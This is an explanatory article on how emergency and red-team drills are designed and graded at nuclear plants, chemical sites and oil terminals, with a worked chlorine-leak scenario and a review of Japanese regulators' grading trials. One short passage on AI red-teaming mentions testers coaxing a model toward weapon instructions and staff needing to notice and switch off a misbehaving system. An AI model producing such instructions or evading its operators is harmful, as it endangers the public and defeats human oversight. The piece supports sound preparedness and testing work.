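# Designing and scoring incident-response and red-team drills for complex technical systems

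## What emergency drills are and who has to hold them

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal of the response to an accident, an attack or a natural disaster. The people who would deal with the real event work through an invented one, either by discussing their response or by carrying it out. Strictly speaking, a drill rehearses a single task, such as sounding an alarm or calling in off-duty staff, but in everyday speech the word covers both. Nuclear power stations, chemical works, airports and hospitals hold exercises, and so do the fire services, police and local governments around them. The law requires exercises in several industries, and regulators treat the results as evidence that a real response would work. It is not fully settled whether a good result deserves that much trust.

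Regulators rely on drills because real emergencies give them little evidence to work with. A US nuclear plant declares an emergency when conditions on site meet set criteria, and assigns it to one of four classes, from least to most severe: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021), compiled from reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists nine declarations for 2020. Two came from small research and test reactors and seven from power plants. Operators later withdrew two of the power plant declarations. The supposed fire at Watts Bar in Tennessee was a smoking transformer, and the suspicious helicopter at Monticello in Minnesota was inspecting power lines for another utility. The other five were for an electrical fire, an earthquake that people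 felt on site, a hurricane warning and two losses of outside power. All nine declarations were Unusual Events, and 2020 was the second year in a row without an Alert.

The NRC counts 94 power reactors at 54 sites. At the 2020 rate, a site would declare an emergency about once in eight years, or once in eleven if withdrawn declarations are excluded, and the emergency would very probably be mild. Declarations were more frequent in earlier years, and Operations Support Services uses a benchmark of about 33 a year. The firm attributes the fall to new classification criteria, so it doesn't show that plants have become safer. High counts can also mislead, because one event can cause many declarations. A single earthquake on the east coast set off seventeen on one day in August 2011. A hurricane warning gives a county no practice in evacuating a town, and nobody can estimate from five mild events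 how well an evacuation would go.

Chemical accidents are more common in total. Figures in the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) imply about 2,800 reportable accidents between 2004 and 2023, or about 140 a year. These are spread over thousands of sites, so most plant managers probably still go a career without one.

### Kinds of exercise

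Many exercise planners in the United States follow the federal Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Training Course* (2024) lists seven kinds of exercise. Four are based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and three on operations (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). Seminars and workshops mostly prepare people and plans, and in a game teams choose moves and deal with the results. The other four are easiest to tell apart through an invented example. A chemical works stores chlorine at the edge of a small town. A hose fails while a tanker is unloading, and the gas drifts towards a school.

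In a tabletop exercise, the works manager, the fire chief, a police officer and the head of the school sit round a table. A moderator announces that the wind has turned and asks what each of them would do. The fire chief would want the main road closed. The discussion readily reveals that the fire service and the police each expected the other to close it, but because nobody actually closes the road, they don't find out that doing so takes forty minutes.

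A drill might consist of one operator calling everybody on the emergency contact list. EPA's *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises* (2026) gives a nearly identical worked example, which it calls a "notification exercise". The caller opens and closes each call by announcing that it is an exercise, then writes down who answered, at what time, and which entries on the list need correcting. Staff afterwards correct every copy of the emergency plan. A site that wants to include 911 first arranges a test call with the local dispatch centre, on its non-emergency line. The exercise shows whether the list works, but not whether an operator would think to call anyone while a gas alarm was sounding.

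In a functional exercise, managers at the works and officials in the county's emergency centre make real decisions and calls under time pressure. The fire engines stay in their station, and someone reads out what the crews would be reporting. In a full-scale exercise, the crews go out, put on their suits, close the road and walk up to the hose, while the school brings its pupils indoors. EPA's "field exercise" comes close to this, since the site has to deploy its people and equipment.

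### Roles and documents

The players are the people who respond to the simulated emergency. Controllers run the scenario. They give the players information, play the parts of people who are not there, and stop the exercise if something really goes wrong. Evaluators observe and score. The controllers work from a master scenario events list, a timed list of injects, which are pieces of news or events that a controller gives to a player. In the chlorine exercise, one line might have a controller, posing as the school secretary, telephone the works' emergency centre at 10:20 to report that forty pupils are coughing. The list also gives the expected response, which is for the centre to tell the school to get everyone indoors and pass the report to the county. An evaluator in the emergency centre has the same line, which the players have not seen, and notes what the staff did and when.

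A tabletop exercise needs fewer staff. *Guidance for a Large Tabletop Exercise for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Weinstein, Bates and colleagues, 1995) describes a moderator who leads the discussion and recorders who note where the players agree, disagree or need clarification. Members of the planning committee generally do not play, but they often serve as moderators or recorders, and recorders may also come from the participating agencies. This is reasonable for a discussion, but in a graded exercise it would mean that agencies marked their own work. Outside evaluators would avoid this problem, but they need training of their own. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has published job qualifications and a task book for the people who evaluate its nuclear exercises (Hess, 2021, *FEMA Releases Radiological Emergency Preparedness Documents*).

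Before a drill, planners write down the scope and objectives, the scenario, the events list and the forms that evaluators will fill in. Weinstein and colleagues allow about six months to prepare a large tabletop exercise, such as one with some fifty decision-makers. They want the final report within three to six months afterwards, because a later one does less good. EPA gives chemical sites 90 days to produce the report. It should describe the scenario, name the participants and their organisations, evaluate the results, recommend changes and set a schedule for acting on them. The schedule is easy to overlook but probably matters most, because a fault found in the drill will still be there during a real leak if nobody corrects it.

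### Training against testing

Exercises train people, who learn their tasks and find the holes in the plan. They also test how well the response would go, for a regulator or a board that wants to know. Weinstein and colleagues describe the tabletop as a teaching aid, held in a "low-stress environment". Players receive the scenario, the topics and a set of preparatory questions beforehand, and a moderator guides them through the exercise on the day. The preparation and guidance help people learn, but they would make the exercise unreliable as a test of the response.

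Coaching during a drill does similar damage. Suppose the operator at the chlorine works starts to dial a number that the fire service stopped using last year. A trainer would stop her at once, and she would remember the correction, but an evaluator has to let the call fail and time how long she takes to find the right number. If the evaluator helps, the record will show a prompt notification that was partly due to the evaluator.

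Players who fail a training exercise despite having the scenario in advance and a coach beside them would very likely fail without that help, so a bad result is still informative. A good result is much less informative. Readers of a drill report therefore need to know what the players had seen beforehand and who was helping them in order to interpret the score.

Timing removes some of the conflict between coaching a team and measuring it. Feedback after the exercise doesn't affect the measurement, and an evaluator's notes make better feedback than anyone's memory. Operators can also coach freely in drills through the year and withhold coaching during the graded exercise. The US nuclear rules have moved in this direction. Plants once held a graded exercise every year. According to a 1996 NRC notice, the Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned in December 1992 for a two-year interval, with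 operators required to maintain their response capability in between. Two years is now the rule. A team that trains for graded exercises may still become good mainly at those exercises.

### Two meanings of red-teaming

Some drills include a live opponent, a red team that plays an intelligent adversary against the defenders. For example, mock attackers try to get past the guards of a nuclear plant, or hired hackers try to break into a company's network while its security staff try to detect and remove them. The defenders are scored on whether they saw the attack, how long they took, and whether they stopped it.

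AI developers usually use "red-team" differently, to mean probing a model for faults. For example, testers write prompts that might coax out instructions for a weapon and record which ones succeed. The result is a list of the model's weaknesses, and the exercise may involve no defenders. A developer could red-team a model this way for months without learning whether its own staff would notice a misbehaving system at three in the morning, which of them could switch it off, or whom they would call. Testing those things requires a drill, with or without an opponent.

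### Who must exercise, and how often

Nuclear and chemical operators have some of the most explicit duties to hold drills. The intervals below come from the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*, the EPA's fact sheet and Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012).

| Who | What | How often |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants and the state, tribal and local governments around them | Evaluated exercise | Every two years |
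| US chemical sites under the Risk Management Program | Notification exercise | Every year |
| Those of the US chemical sites that respond with their own staff | Tabletop exercise | One before 21 December 2026, then at least every three years |
| Those of the US chemical sites that respond with their own staff | Field exercise | One by 15 March 2027, then at least every ten years |
| EU sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances | Test of the emergency plans inside and outside the site | At least every three years |

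At nuclear plants, the NRC oversees the response on site and FEMA oversees the response off site. FEMA's programme for the surrounding governments is in its fifth decade, according to its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023). Each of the 54 sites holds an evaluated exercise every two years. That makes about 27 a year, roughly four times the number of emergencies that power plants declared in 2020. NRC staff from headquarters and the regions typically join four of the full-scale exercises each year.

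The exercises also follow an eight-year cycle, and in each cycle every plant must practice responding to a hostile-action scenario, meaning an armed attack or something like it. The NRC notes in its instructions to inspectors that the regulation does not specify when in the cycle this exercise must take place. A plant could therefore hold one at the start of a cycle and the next at the end of the following cycle, about fourteen years later, when few of the same people would be on shift. The NRC discourages this.

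The EU directive is called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976. At "upper-tier" sites the operator draws up an internal emergency plan, and a public authority draws up an external one for the surroundings, unless the competent authority decides, with reasons, that the site does not need an external plan. Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years and update them where necessary. Member states counted 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022, about 43 per cent of them upper-tier, so operators should be testing about 1,600 internal plans a year. However, Article 12 does not define a test. Its wording could cover both an afternoon's discussion in one country and a full deployment in another, so neighbours learn little from being told only that a site has tested its plan.

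US chemical sites come under the Risk Management Program if they hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The heavier duties fall only on "responding" sites, which plan to tackle a release with their own people and equipment. A site that relies on the public fire service must hold an annual notification exercise and meet local responders every year to keep plans current. Local responders have no duties under these rules. EPA strongly encourages sites to involve them, but if they decline, the site need only document that it asked. A site can therefore meet its obligation with a field exercise that doesn't include the local fire brigade and so doesn't test how the site and the brigade would work together. Local agencies can also agree in writing that a field exercise every ten years is impractical, and any field exercise a site has held since 15 March 2017 already counts.

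These duties may change before some of them fall due. On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to amend the programme, including its provisions on emergency response exercises. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's notice dated 7 August, still treated the change as a proposal, and Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reported that the agency expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. EPA's general argument for the package is that it would lift burdens where no specific data show that the current standards reduce the number of accidental releases. Whatever its merits for the prevention rules, that test suits exercises badly, because they rehearse the response to a release and even an excellent one could leave the number of releases unchanged.

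## How a scenario is built

When an operator has to hold an exercise, its planners invent the accident largely by working backwards. They decide which parts of the response they want to see, then look for an accident that would require them. *Guidance for Preparing Scenarios for Emergency Preparedness Exercises at Nuclear Generating Stations*, a draft handbook that Martin, Hickey and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 1986, describes the work step by step. The regulations have changed since then, but the steps still make sense, and most would suit a chemical plant.

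### From capabilities to objectives

Planners begin by agreeing who will take part and which capabilities to test. At a nuclear plant these usually include recognising and classifying the accident, notifying the authorities, estimating the dose to the public and advising whether people should shelter or leave. The exercise should also cover faults found in earlier exercises, to check that the corrections worked.

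Each capability then becomes an objective that an evaluator can observe. Martin and colleagues contrast an objective to demonstrate the deployment of radiation monitoring teams with one to show that the teams can assess radiation quickly and accurately. A team could meet the first objective even if it drove to the wrong field and misread its meter. Without a time limit in minutes, two evaluators are still unlikely to agree on what counts as "quickly" in the second.

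The organisations being tested have a large say in what a drill covers. The plant's emergency planner agrees the onsite objectives with the plant's managers, each outside agency supplies its own list, and the planner and agencies negotiate the joint objectives. These organisations know their weak points better than any outsider does, but they can also leave one out. Regulators check the objectives against the rules, but a plant can meet the rules and still avoid testing something it does badly.

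### Finding an accident and its numbers

An exercise can't test a capability that its scenario doesn't require. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example from the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Operators rehearsed a reactor test in a simulator, each with a colleague alongside to catch mistakes. The operators carried out the steps correctly, so the rehearsals never showed whether the colleagues would catch a mistake. In the real test two days later, with some different people at the controls, an operator turned a switch the wrong way and the colleague missed it. The operator then did it three more times, and the reactor's power rose by 8 per cent in a test that should have left it unchanged.

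Planners can base the accident on the plant's safety analyses and on studies of how reactors might fail. They can also trade scenarios with other plants, which Martin and colleagues describe as one of the easier methods. A nuclear exercise usually escalates through the emergency classes, and planners control this through the failure of barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as the metal cladding of the fuel and the containment building. Failure or expected failure of one barrier generally means an Alert, of two a Site Area Emergency, and of three a General Emergency. Escalating gradually makes participants notice and classify the early signs, which they would not have to do if the exercise opened with a catastrophe.

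Planners set the size of the release by working backward from the public's dose. The plant and the surrounding governments first agree how large a dose the public should appear to receive, and in which districts. The planners then assume some weather, calculate the release rate that would produce that dose, and look for equipment failures that would cause it. This guarantees that the county has something to do, but it also means that the size of the accident depends on the needs of the exercise rather than on what the plant would be likely to release.

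The data then have to agree with one another, because for many players they are the only sign of the accident. If a pump draws 10,000 gallons a minute from a tank, the tank's level has to fall at that rate. Martin and colleagues describe a frequent error in which one writer traces the radioactive material outwards from the core and another works back from the dose in the fields. Their figures for the ventilation system do not match, so the gas seems to become more radioactive on its way up the stack. Good players would spend time trying to explain this, and an evaluator might well mark them down for the delay.

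If planners calculate the field readings with the players' own dose software and the same inputs, the readings will also match the players' forecasts exactly, which real readings never do. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend using a method that is consistent with the plant's but different from it. They also want players to receive raw readings, such as counts per minute on a meter, and to do the conversions themselves.

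### The events list, the extent of play and the controllers

Once the planners have settled the accident and its data, they write the master scenario events list. The handbook's sample page gives each message a number, a real time, a scenario time, a description, a sender, a receiver and an expected action. It has two columns for time because controllers sometimes move the scenario's clock forward. Contingency messages have letters instead of numbers, and controllers deliver them only if the players haven't done something that the rest of the scenario depends on. On the sample page, laboratory results at 06:17 should lead the plant supervisor to order another sample of reactor coolant. If the supervisor hasn't done so by 06:25, a controller delivers a message to order one. The message keeps the exercise on course, but it is a form of coaching, so the record needs to show that it was delivered.

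The participants also agree on the extent of play, meaning what each will do and what they will only simulate. In a reactor exercise, the operators taking part use a simulator or data sheets while a normal shift runs the plant. Martin and colleagues want players to perform anything that doesn't affect the plant, such as putting on breathing apparatus or taking air samples. Players explain what they would do for steps that are too dangerous, slow or expensive to perform. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the current procedure for inspectors who review scenarios, players should not normally be in position before the alarm. Some facilities may position them early to save time if they document the reason, but the exercise then gives no evidence of how long those players would take to arrive.

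Experts who won't take part in the drill then check the draft for clever ways out of the accident. A valve that has lost its electric motor is a typical weak spot, because an operator can walk over and turn it by hand. To prevent this, the writers may have to change the scenario so that the valve itself is broken or the room has a high radiation level.

Martin and colleagues allow up to six months for the whole process. The finished scenario goes to the regulators six to eight weeks before the exercise, and the controllers start training at about the same time. They learn when to hand over data, how to respond when players do something unexpected and how to avoid giving hints. The evaluators get their assignments and training only in the last week or two, which seems late given that the results will be based on their notes.

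The NRC (2016) told its inspectors to treat failure to submit a scenario 60 days before an exercise as an apparent violation. About 45 days before the exercise, inspectors now meet the plant's planners and FEMA to review the scenario. They check that it is credible. For example, a melted core should raise radiation levels inside the plant, and a release should not start before the failure that causes it. The operator remains responsible for the technical details, and the NRC budgets only ten to twelve hours for the review.

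### Information that players have to earn

The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2012), an earlier version of the same procedure, included a rule that players should, as far as possible, "earn" information about the event. A player earns a reading by doing whatever would produce it in a real accident. Martin and colleagues had already made much the same distinction. Controllers volunteer anything that would attract attention by itself, such as an alarm on the main control board, smoke or a strange noise. They hold back the reading on a rear panel until somebody walks round to look at it, and the state of a distant pump until somebody goes there or calls. A rescue team learns how contaminated a casualty is only if it has brought a suitable meter.

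Much of the difficulty in a real emergency is working out what to ask. If a controller gives the emergency centre a complete status sheet every 15 minutes, the drill tests how staff use information but not whether they can find it. Requiring players to seek out information makes more work for the controllers, who need to have every number a player might reasonably request and judge on the spot whether the player has done enough to get it.

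The current procedure no longer contains the general rule. The word "earned" appears only in a table about the local authorities' dose assessments, where it describes an option. The NRC (2026) presented the new text as part of a wider revision under an executive order and the federal ADVANCE Act, but its notice of changes does not mention this one. Inspectors must still check that scenarios are challenging, so they could object to one that gave everything away, but they no longer have an explicit instruction to look for this.

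### A constructed example

The invented chlorine works shows how the pieces fit together. It holds a full-scale exercise with three objectives:

- The shift supervisor reports the leak to the county within ten minutes of the first alarm.
- The works' emergency centre tells the school to bring everyone indoors, at the latest five minutes after hearing that gas has reached it, and keeps them there until the readings at the school have fallen.
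- Two responders in breathing apparatus stop the leak while two more stand by to rescue them.

| Time | No. | Inject | Recipient | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | Gas alarm at the tanker bay | Shift supervisor | Clears the bay and calls the county |
| 10:04 | 2 | Tanker driver, played by a controller, arrives with streaming eyes and reports a split hose | Gate guard | Calls first aid, asks whether the valve is shut and tells the supervisor |
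| 10:10 | A | Only if nobody has called the county: a "motorist" telephones about a smell of bleach | Shift supervisor | Reports the leak to the county |
| 10:20 | 3 | "School secretary" telephones: forty pupils are coughing | Works' emergency centre | Tells the school to get everyone indoors and passes the report to the county |
| 10:30 | 4 | Meter reading at the school gate: 7 parts per million | Fire crew | Reports the reading and the place to the county |
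| 10:40 | 5 | Description of the split hose and half-open valve | Works' responders | Close the valve and report the time |
| 10:50 | 6 | Alarm at the tanker bay clears | Shift supervisor | Tells the county and asks for a new reading at the school |
| 10:55 | 7 | "Head teacher" telephones: parents want to take their children home | Works' emergency centre | Keeps everyone indoors until the reading falls |

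The numbers behind the table come from a short calculation. Chlorine escapes at half a kilogram a second for fifty minutes, so the tanker should end up 1,500 kilograms lighter. The school is 1,200 metres downwind and the wind blows at 2 metres a second, so the gas takes ten minutes to get there. It arrives at 10:10, and the last of it passes at about 11:00. A textbook formula for a steady release at ground level gives the concentration in the middle of the plume:

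C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Q is the release rate, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the gas has spread sideways and upwards. At that distance, σy and σz would be about 91 and 43 metres on an overcast day in open country. The result is about 20 milligrams per cubic metre, or 7 parts per million. Chlorine is heavier than air and stays near the ground, so a real planner would use a better model, but the steps would be the same.

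The last inject is harder than it looks because gas is still passing the school at 10:55, even though the leak has stopped by then. A centre that let the children go would be sending them out into the gas.

Players get three of the facts only by asking or checking. The driver mentions the open valve only if the guard asks. The controller gives the wind direction only to someone who checks the weather display, and the fire crew gets its reading only after switching on the meter. If the centre checked the wind at 10:03, it could warn the school before any gas arrived, and the secretary's call would then make no sense. The controller therefore needs a second version of the call, in which the secretary reports that everyone is indoors and asks how long they must stay.

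Fast responders would cause more trouble. If they closed the valve at 10:20, the gas would be gone from the school by 10:30, and the fire crew's reading and the head teacher's question would no longer serve a purpose. The controllers could accept this and finish early, or announce that the valve had jammed.

### What nuclear plants have to cover

Plants can't choose their accidents entirely freely. In 2012 the NRC listed the kinds of scenario that inspectors should look for across the eight-year cycle:

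- a hostile action, with the police taking part;
- repairs to equipment that the attackers have damaged, after the attack has ended but before the police have secured the site;
- an accident with no release, or one too small to require protection of the public;
- a release that requires people to evacuate or shelter;
- an accident that starts as a Site Area or General Emergency, or becomes one within 30 minutes;
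- a successful simulated repair that prevents or limits damage to the core, the reactor vessel or the containment;
- use of the plant's special equipment and strategies for limiting a severe accident;
- each type of reactor on the site.

A cycle has four graded exercises, so one exercise often has to cover several items. The current procedure refers inspectors to the regulation for the required elements. Hostile action particularly strains the response because it can require the same people to be in two places at once. The NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) gives the example of police officers who are supposed to direct traffic during an evacuation but might be responding to the attack instead.

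Scenarios must also differ from recent ones to prevent preconditioning, the habit of acting on a familiar pattern. In 2012 the NRC's checklist allowed a scenario to share only one emergency action level (a preset condition for declaring an emergency) with the previous exercise or with the practice sessions for the new one. It also ruled out any scenario the plant had used in a drill during the previous two years. Under the 2026 version, scenarios should be "reasonably varied" from those of the last two years, and plants may reuse some action levels. If a plant repeats whole scenarios, inspectors should note how it keeps the details from the players. The "reasonably varied" standard is looser than the 2012 limits, and two inspectors could easily apply it differently.

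FEMA/NRC's *Exercise Scenario Task Force* (2008) summarises 1,557 comments from 20 focus groups with 612 exercise players, most of them from government. Nearly half of the 913 comments on scenarios concerned fast-moving accidents and whether exercises should always reach a General Emergency, the top emergency class. Supporters of change argued that players who always expect a General Emergency work through a checklist and pay less attention to the accident. Opponents replied that a milder scenario might give no practice in evacuation and dose assessment, and that with high staff turnover some people would never rehearse their full role.

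Some participants also thought that compulsory variety could make exercises easier to predict. The proposals called for three kinds of release in each cycle, which then lasted six years and had only three exercises, so anyone who had seen two could have worked out the third. The longer cycle makes this harder, but many police officers on the participant list would still give away a hostile-action exercise.

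### Fitting an accident into a working day

A county usually needs a simulated release to show that it would protect the public. The release has to start early enough for the county to act and finish before the exercise ends. *Methodology for development of scenarios for nuclear power plant emergency exercises*, a 1987 conference paper, acknowledges that this takes an "improbable scenario". Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that planners often combine individually credible events into an implausible series.

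Suppose that a scenario requires three safety systems to fail together, and that each fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. This calculation understates the chance of a joint failure, because an earthquake or a flood can disable several systems at once. A scenario with a common cause would be easier to believe than a run of unrelated breakdowns, which mainly teaches players to expect another breakdown.

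The handbook's sample scenario shows the compromises. At 06:30 a hurricane warning produces an Alert, which brings in the emergency staff. At 07:30 an unrelated reactor fault causes a serious coolant leak and a Site Area Emergency. At 08:30 the hurricane turns away. A hatch fails at 09:00, and radioactive gas escapes until 11:15, when the pressure drops far enough for the hatch to reseal. At about noon the controllers brief the players and move the clock forward 24 hours so that recovery can begin after lunch. Elsewhere in the handbook, Martin and colleagues caution planners about using bad weather to reach an Alert before a coolant accident, because this is unrealistic and can confuse the players.

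In the sample, federal agencies have finished activating by 11:00, three and a half hours after the coolant leak began, and some are already helping. Participants in the 2008 focus groups thought 12 to 36 hours was more realistic for federal responders to a hostile action. A compressed exercise can therefore give a county help that it would have to do without for the whole first day.

Compression also limits what evaluators can conclude from a drill's outcome. Controllers need the release to happen, so if a team tries to repair a pump too early, they may say the spare part is missing. A team that never thought of the repair would face the same release at the same time. Evaluators can still score each team's actions, but they can't use the size of the release to judge them. The NRC's 2012 checklist partly addressed this by requiring that some repairs succeed.

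Lochbaum mostly criticises the timing and length of the exercises. Planners schedule them many months ahead, so the main responders can make sure they are not on holiday. The exercises take place on weekdays in working hours and nearly always end within a handful of hours, whereas real accidents are unscheduled and can last for weeks. The criticism of the timing is slightly too broad, since the NRC's 2012 list of elements for the cycle included staffing the emergency centres between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m. The criticism of the length is much harder to answer, because a team that performs well until mid-afternoon has not shown that a competent second team exists or that it could hand over to one.

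Southern Exposure 2015, a five-day exercise at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, continued well past the initial emergency (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*). The first day, 21 July, was an ordinary graded exercise. On the second, state and county officials worked on housing for evacuees. On the third, participants assumed that two weeks had passed and dealt with problems such as contaminated farmland and food. Two more days in September covered long-term recovery.

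The later days exposed problems that a short exercise would have missed. Officials were unsure when the nuclear industry's liability insurance would pay and when federal disaster aid would, which would matter a great deal to displaced families staying in motels. The larger number of participants also slowed the dispatch of monitoring teams. But the exercise skipped ahead in time to reach the later weeks, and the organisers had still fixed the dates in advance. It tested decisions that come up two weeks into an accident, but not whether people could keep working through those two weeks.

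It also showed why longer exercises are hard to run. So many newcomers took part that details leaked, and the planners had to revise the scenario twice. Martin and colleagues note that state and local governments may also be able to play only in normal hours because they can't pay overtime. Every extra day takes police officers, firefighters and plant staff away from their regular work. Staff turnover also favours frequent short exercises over rare long ones, since a county official may leave before the next long one.

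Short exercises are probably the right choice for most occasions, provided nobody treats them as evidence of how responders would perform on the second day of an emergency. Lochbaum thinks they have considerable value, and suggests something like Southern Exposure at least once a decade for each plant owner and local government. For ordinary exercises he proposes cheaper changes: removing one or two of the main responders, delaying others at the door as if they had been called from bed, and changing shifts after three or four hours. The shift change would need a second trained team for an afternoon, and failure to find one would reveal an important gap in the plant's preparedness.

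## Obstacles and surprises that players do not expect

Staff who take part in many exercises learn how exercises usually go. When the NRC published its amended emergency-preparedness rules in the Federal Register (2011), it listed four features of almost every graded exercise at US nuclear plants. Controllers did not let staff bring the accident under control before a radioactive release. The release came after staff declared a General Emergency, and it ended before the exercise did. The emergency also rose through the emergency classes one at a time.

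A county official who knows this pattern can have the evacuation order ready at the Site Area Emergency, because the General Emergency always follows. To an evaluator, she will look just as quick as a colleague who studied the plant's data and worked out that people had to leave. But in a real accident, if the operators got a pump running at the last minute, she could send thousands of people onto the roads for nothing. Experiments with airline pilots have found that surprise itself also makes a task harder.

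In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to develop scenarios that would avoid such "anticipatory responses". Under the 2011 rule, plants must use scenarios that give reasonable assurance that players are not preconditioned. The scenarios must cover a wide range of releases and events, and plants must record what each exercise in the cycle contained. The NRC considered a voluntary programme instead, but it could not have made the changes permanent.

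The 2012 guidance added practical checks to the limits on repeated scenarios. The NRC told inspectors to make sure that the opening conditions gave no obvious clue about which equipment would fail. A plant could rehearse an armed attack with the same staff who would play in the graded exercise, but it had to change details such as the direction of the attack, the number of attackers and the casualties. The rule was less strict about controllers who block repairs. It describes practice drills in which staff can solve the problem themselves "rather than have controllers intervene", which implies that controllers often intervene in graded exercises.

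Even when scenarios vary, players still know the date of the drill, and they usually know that their colleagues and equipment will be available. Planners can make some of these things unpredictable too.

### No notice of the date

US agencies regularly hold oil-spill exercises without warning. An official tells a company about an imaginary spill, and the company must carry out its response plan with whoever is available. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets quotas of up to four exercises a year for each of 41 units, for a total of about 140 at ports and on ships.

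At a terminal that handles floating oils, the company should have barriers on the water within one hour, and skimmers with storage for the recovered oil within two. Delivering the equipment to the site does not count. The Coast Guard treats these times as planning criteria and lets its units allow some extra time if conditions on the day justify it. Managers can also sometimes roughly predict the date of an exercise. Coast Guard units with 12 or fewer facilities rotate exercises among them, so in a port with eight terminals and four exercises a year, a manager whose terminal has just passed can expect nearly two years before the next one.

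The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore wells and platforms, held 14 unannounced exercises in 2018 and 14 in 2019. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) reports that some members of the companies' response teams let the first call go to voicemail because they took the unfamiliar number for a spam caller. An announced exercise would probably have missed this problem because they would have been expecting the call.

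Surprise also caused some confusion in several large exercises, where companies mistook evaluators and other exercise staff for players, delaying the response. BSEE planned to stop combining the roles and to consider badges or vests. The surprise can also wear off before the exercise ends. According to Offshore's *BSEE conducts unannounced oil spill response exercise* (2022), BSEE tested the management team of the oil company Equinor on 24 May and held the equipment deployment on 1 June. Even if the first call was a complete surprise, Equinor had eight days before it had to deploy anything.

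States vary in how much they use unannounced drills. The *2025 Drills High Level Summary Table* (2026), from the west-coast Oil Spill Task Force, compares members' practices. Alaska holds unannounced drills "sparingly", while California takes part in one BSEE exercise a year and is revising its own programme. After a poor exercise, Alaska may require the company to hold another or amend its plan.

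Neither the U.S. Coast Guard's requirements for 2026 nor BSEE's summary gives pass rates, which would help outsiders judge the exercises. The Coast Guard reports the exercises to the Department of Homeland Security as a performance measure. It also publicises some individual results, such as its finding that a fuel company in Guam performed satisfactorily in May 2024.

Published pass rates would need careful reading in any case. If each company in a port has a 70 per cent chance of passing, the port will have a perfect pass rate across its four exercises in about one year out of four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Larger ports should choose facilities by risk, so they might also show a lower rate than small ports that rotate through theirs, even if their companies were equally good.

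### Calling staff in at night

Nuclear plants also surprise their own staff in a narrower way, with call-in tests. The night shift can run the reactor and start the response, but most of the people who would fill the emergency centres are at home. In a call-in test, the plant sends out its alert without warning, and staff typically reply with whether they are fit for duty and how long they would take to arrive. Nobody has to travel, so the test is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether someone who estimates forty minutes could arrive in that time. The off-hours exercise on the NRC's 2012 list is a stronger test, because staff have to fill the centres in real time.

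Plants need more than one qualified person for each post, and even four can leave a post empty. Suppose a plant has 20 posts, with four qualified people for each, and each person is independently available with probability 0.7. The chance that all four people for a post are unavailable is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. The probability of filling all 20 posts is therefore (1 − 0.0081)²⁰, or about 0.85, so the plant will have at least one empty post about one night in seven.

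This assumes that absences are independent. On a public holiday, or if many phones treat the alert as spam, several candidates for the same post will be missing at once and the result will be worse. Plant staff therefore learn more from tests on different kinds of night than from many tests on ordinary weeknights.

During an armed attack, staff may be unable to enter the site, so the 2011 rule requires an alternative place where they can gather. The Federal Register notes that some plants had chosen not to activate parts of their emergency staff until the site was secure, but the NRC thought it prudent to assemble them promptly. If every call-in test sent staff to their usual building, they would be practising the wrong response to an attack.

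### Undisclosed scenarios in Japan

Japan's nuclear regulator considers how much the players knew about the scenario as well as how well they responded. The secretariat of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), 原子力規制庁, reports on trials of new drill methods and grades in *緊急時対応能力の実効性の向上に係る令和４年度の試行結果及び今後の方針* (2023). It counts a scenario as undisclosed only if players have received nothing, even in rehearsals, that would let them foresee it. They may know how the plant was running beforehand and what starts the accident, such as an earthquake.

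The trial grades run from A to C. For realism, an exercise earns an A if all of the organisation's play is undisclosed and the scenario calls for improvisation, for example by a commander in the field. If players know some or all of the scenario, the exercise earns a B, which the scheme describes as maintaining a by-the-book response. A scenario unrelated to the year's aims earns a C.

Operators and the regulator did not always agree on what deserved an A. At the Shika plant, Hokuriku Electric rehearsed repairing a power line after an earthquake, kept the whole scenario from the players, and gave itself an A. The secretariat agreed that the scenario was undisclosed but proposed a B, because the players spent most of the drill in discussion at desks and did very little repair in the field. The B seems right, since hiding the scenario doesn't help much if the players only have to talk about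 it.

The scheme also grades the difficulty of targets. A target has "moderate difficulty" if the chance of meeting it is about 50 per cent. Annual plans need targets based on that standard to earn an A, and easy targets lower the grade to a B. The secretariat considered Shika's targets easy, partly because the exercise included no added malfunctions or branching decisions. An operator that follows the standard should expect to miss about half of its targets, so a perfect record would suggest that they were too easy. The report doesn't explain how to estimate the chance of meeting a target.

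Graders could disagree about how well participants had handled a small obstacle, even when they had watched the same event. In one exercise a fax failed and nobody sent the notification by another route. The operator gave itself an A because its staff had carried out the sending procedure, but the secretariat gave a B because the notification had not arrived. In another case a video link failed and the operator marked itself down for sharing its status display late, but the secretariat gave an A because its own staff had received the display in time by other means. The secretariat's approach is better because an obstacle tests whether people can get the job done when the normal method fails.

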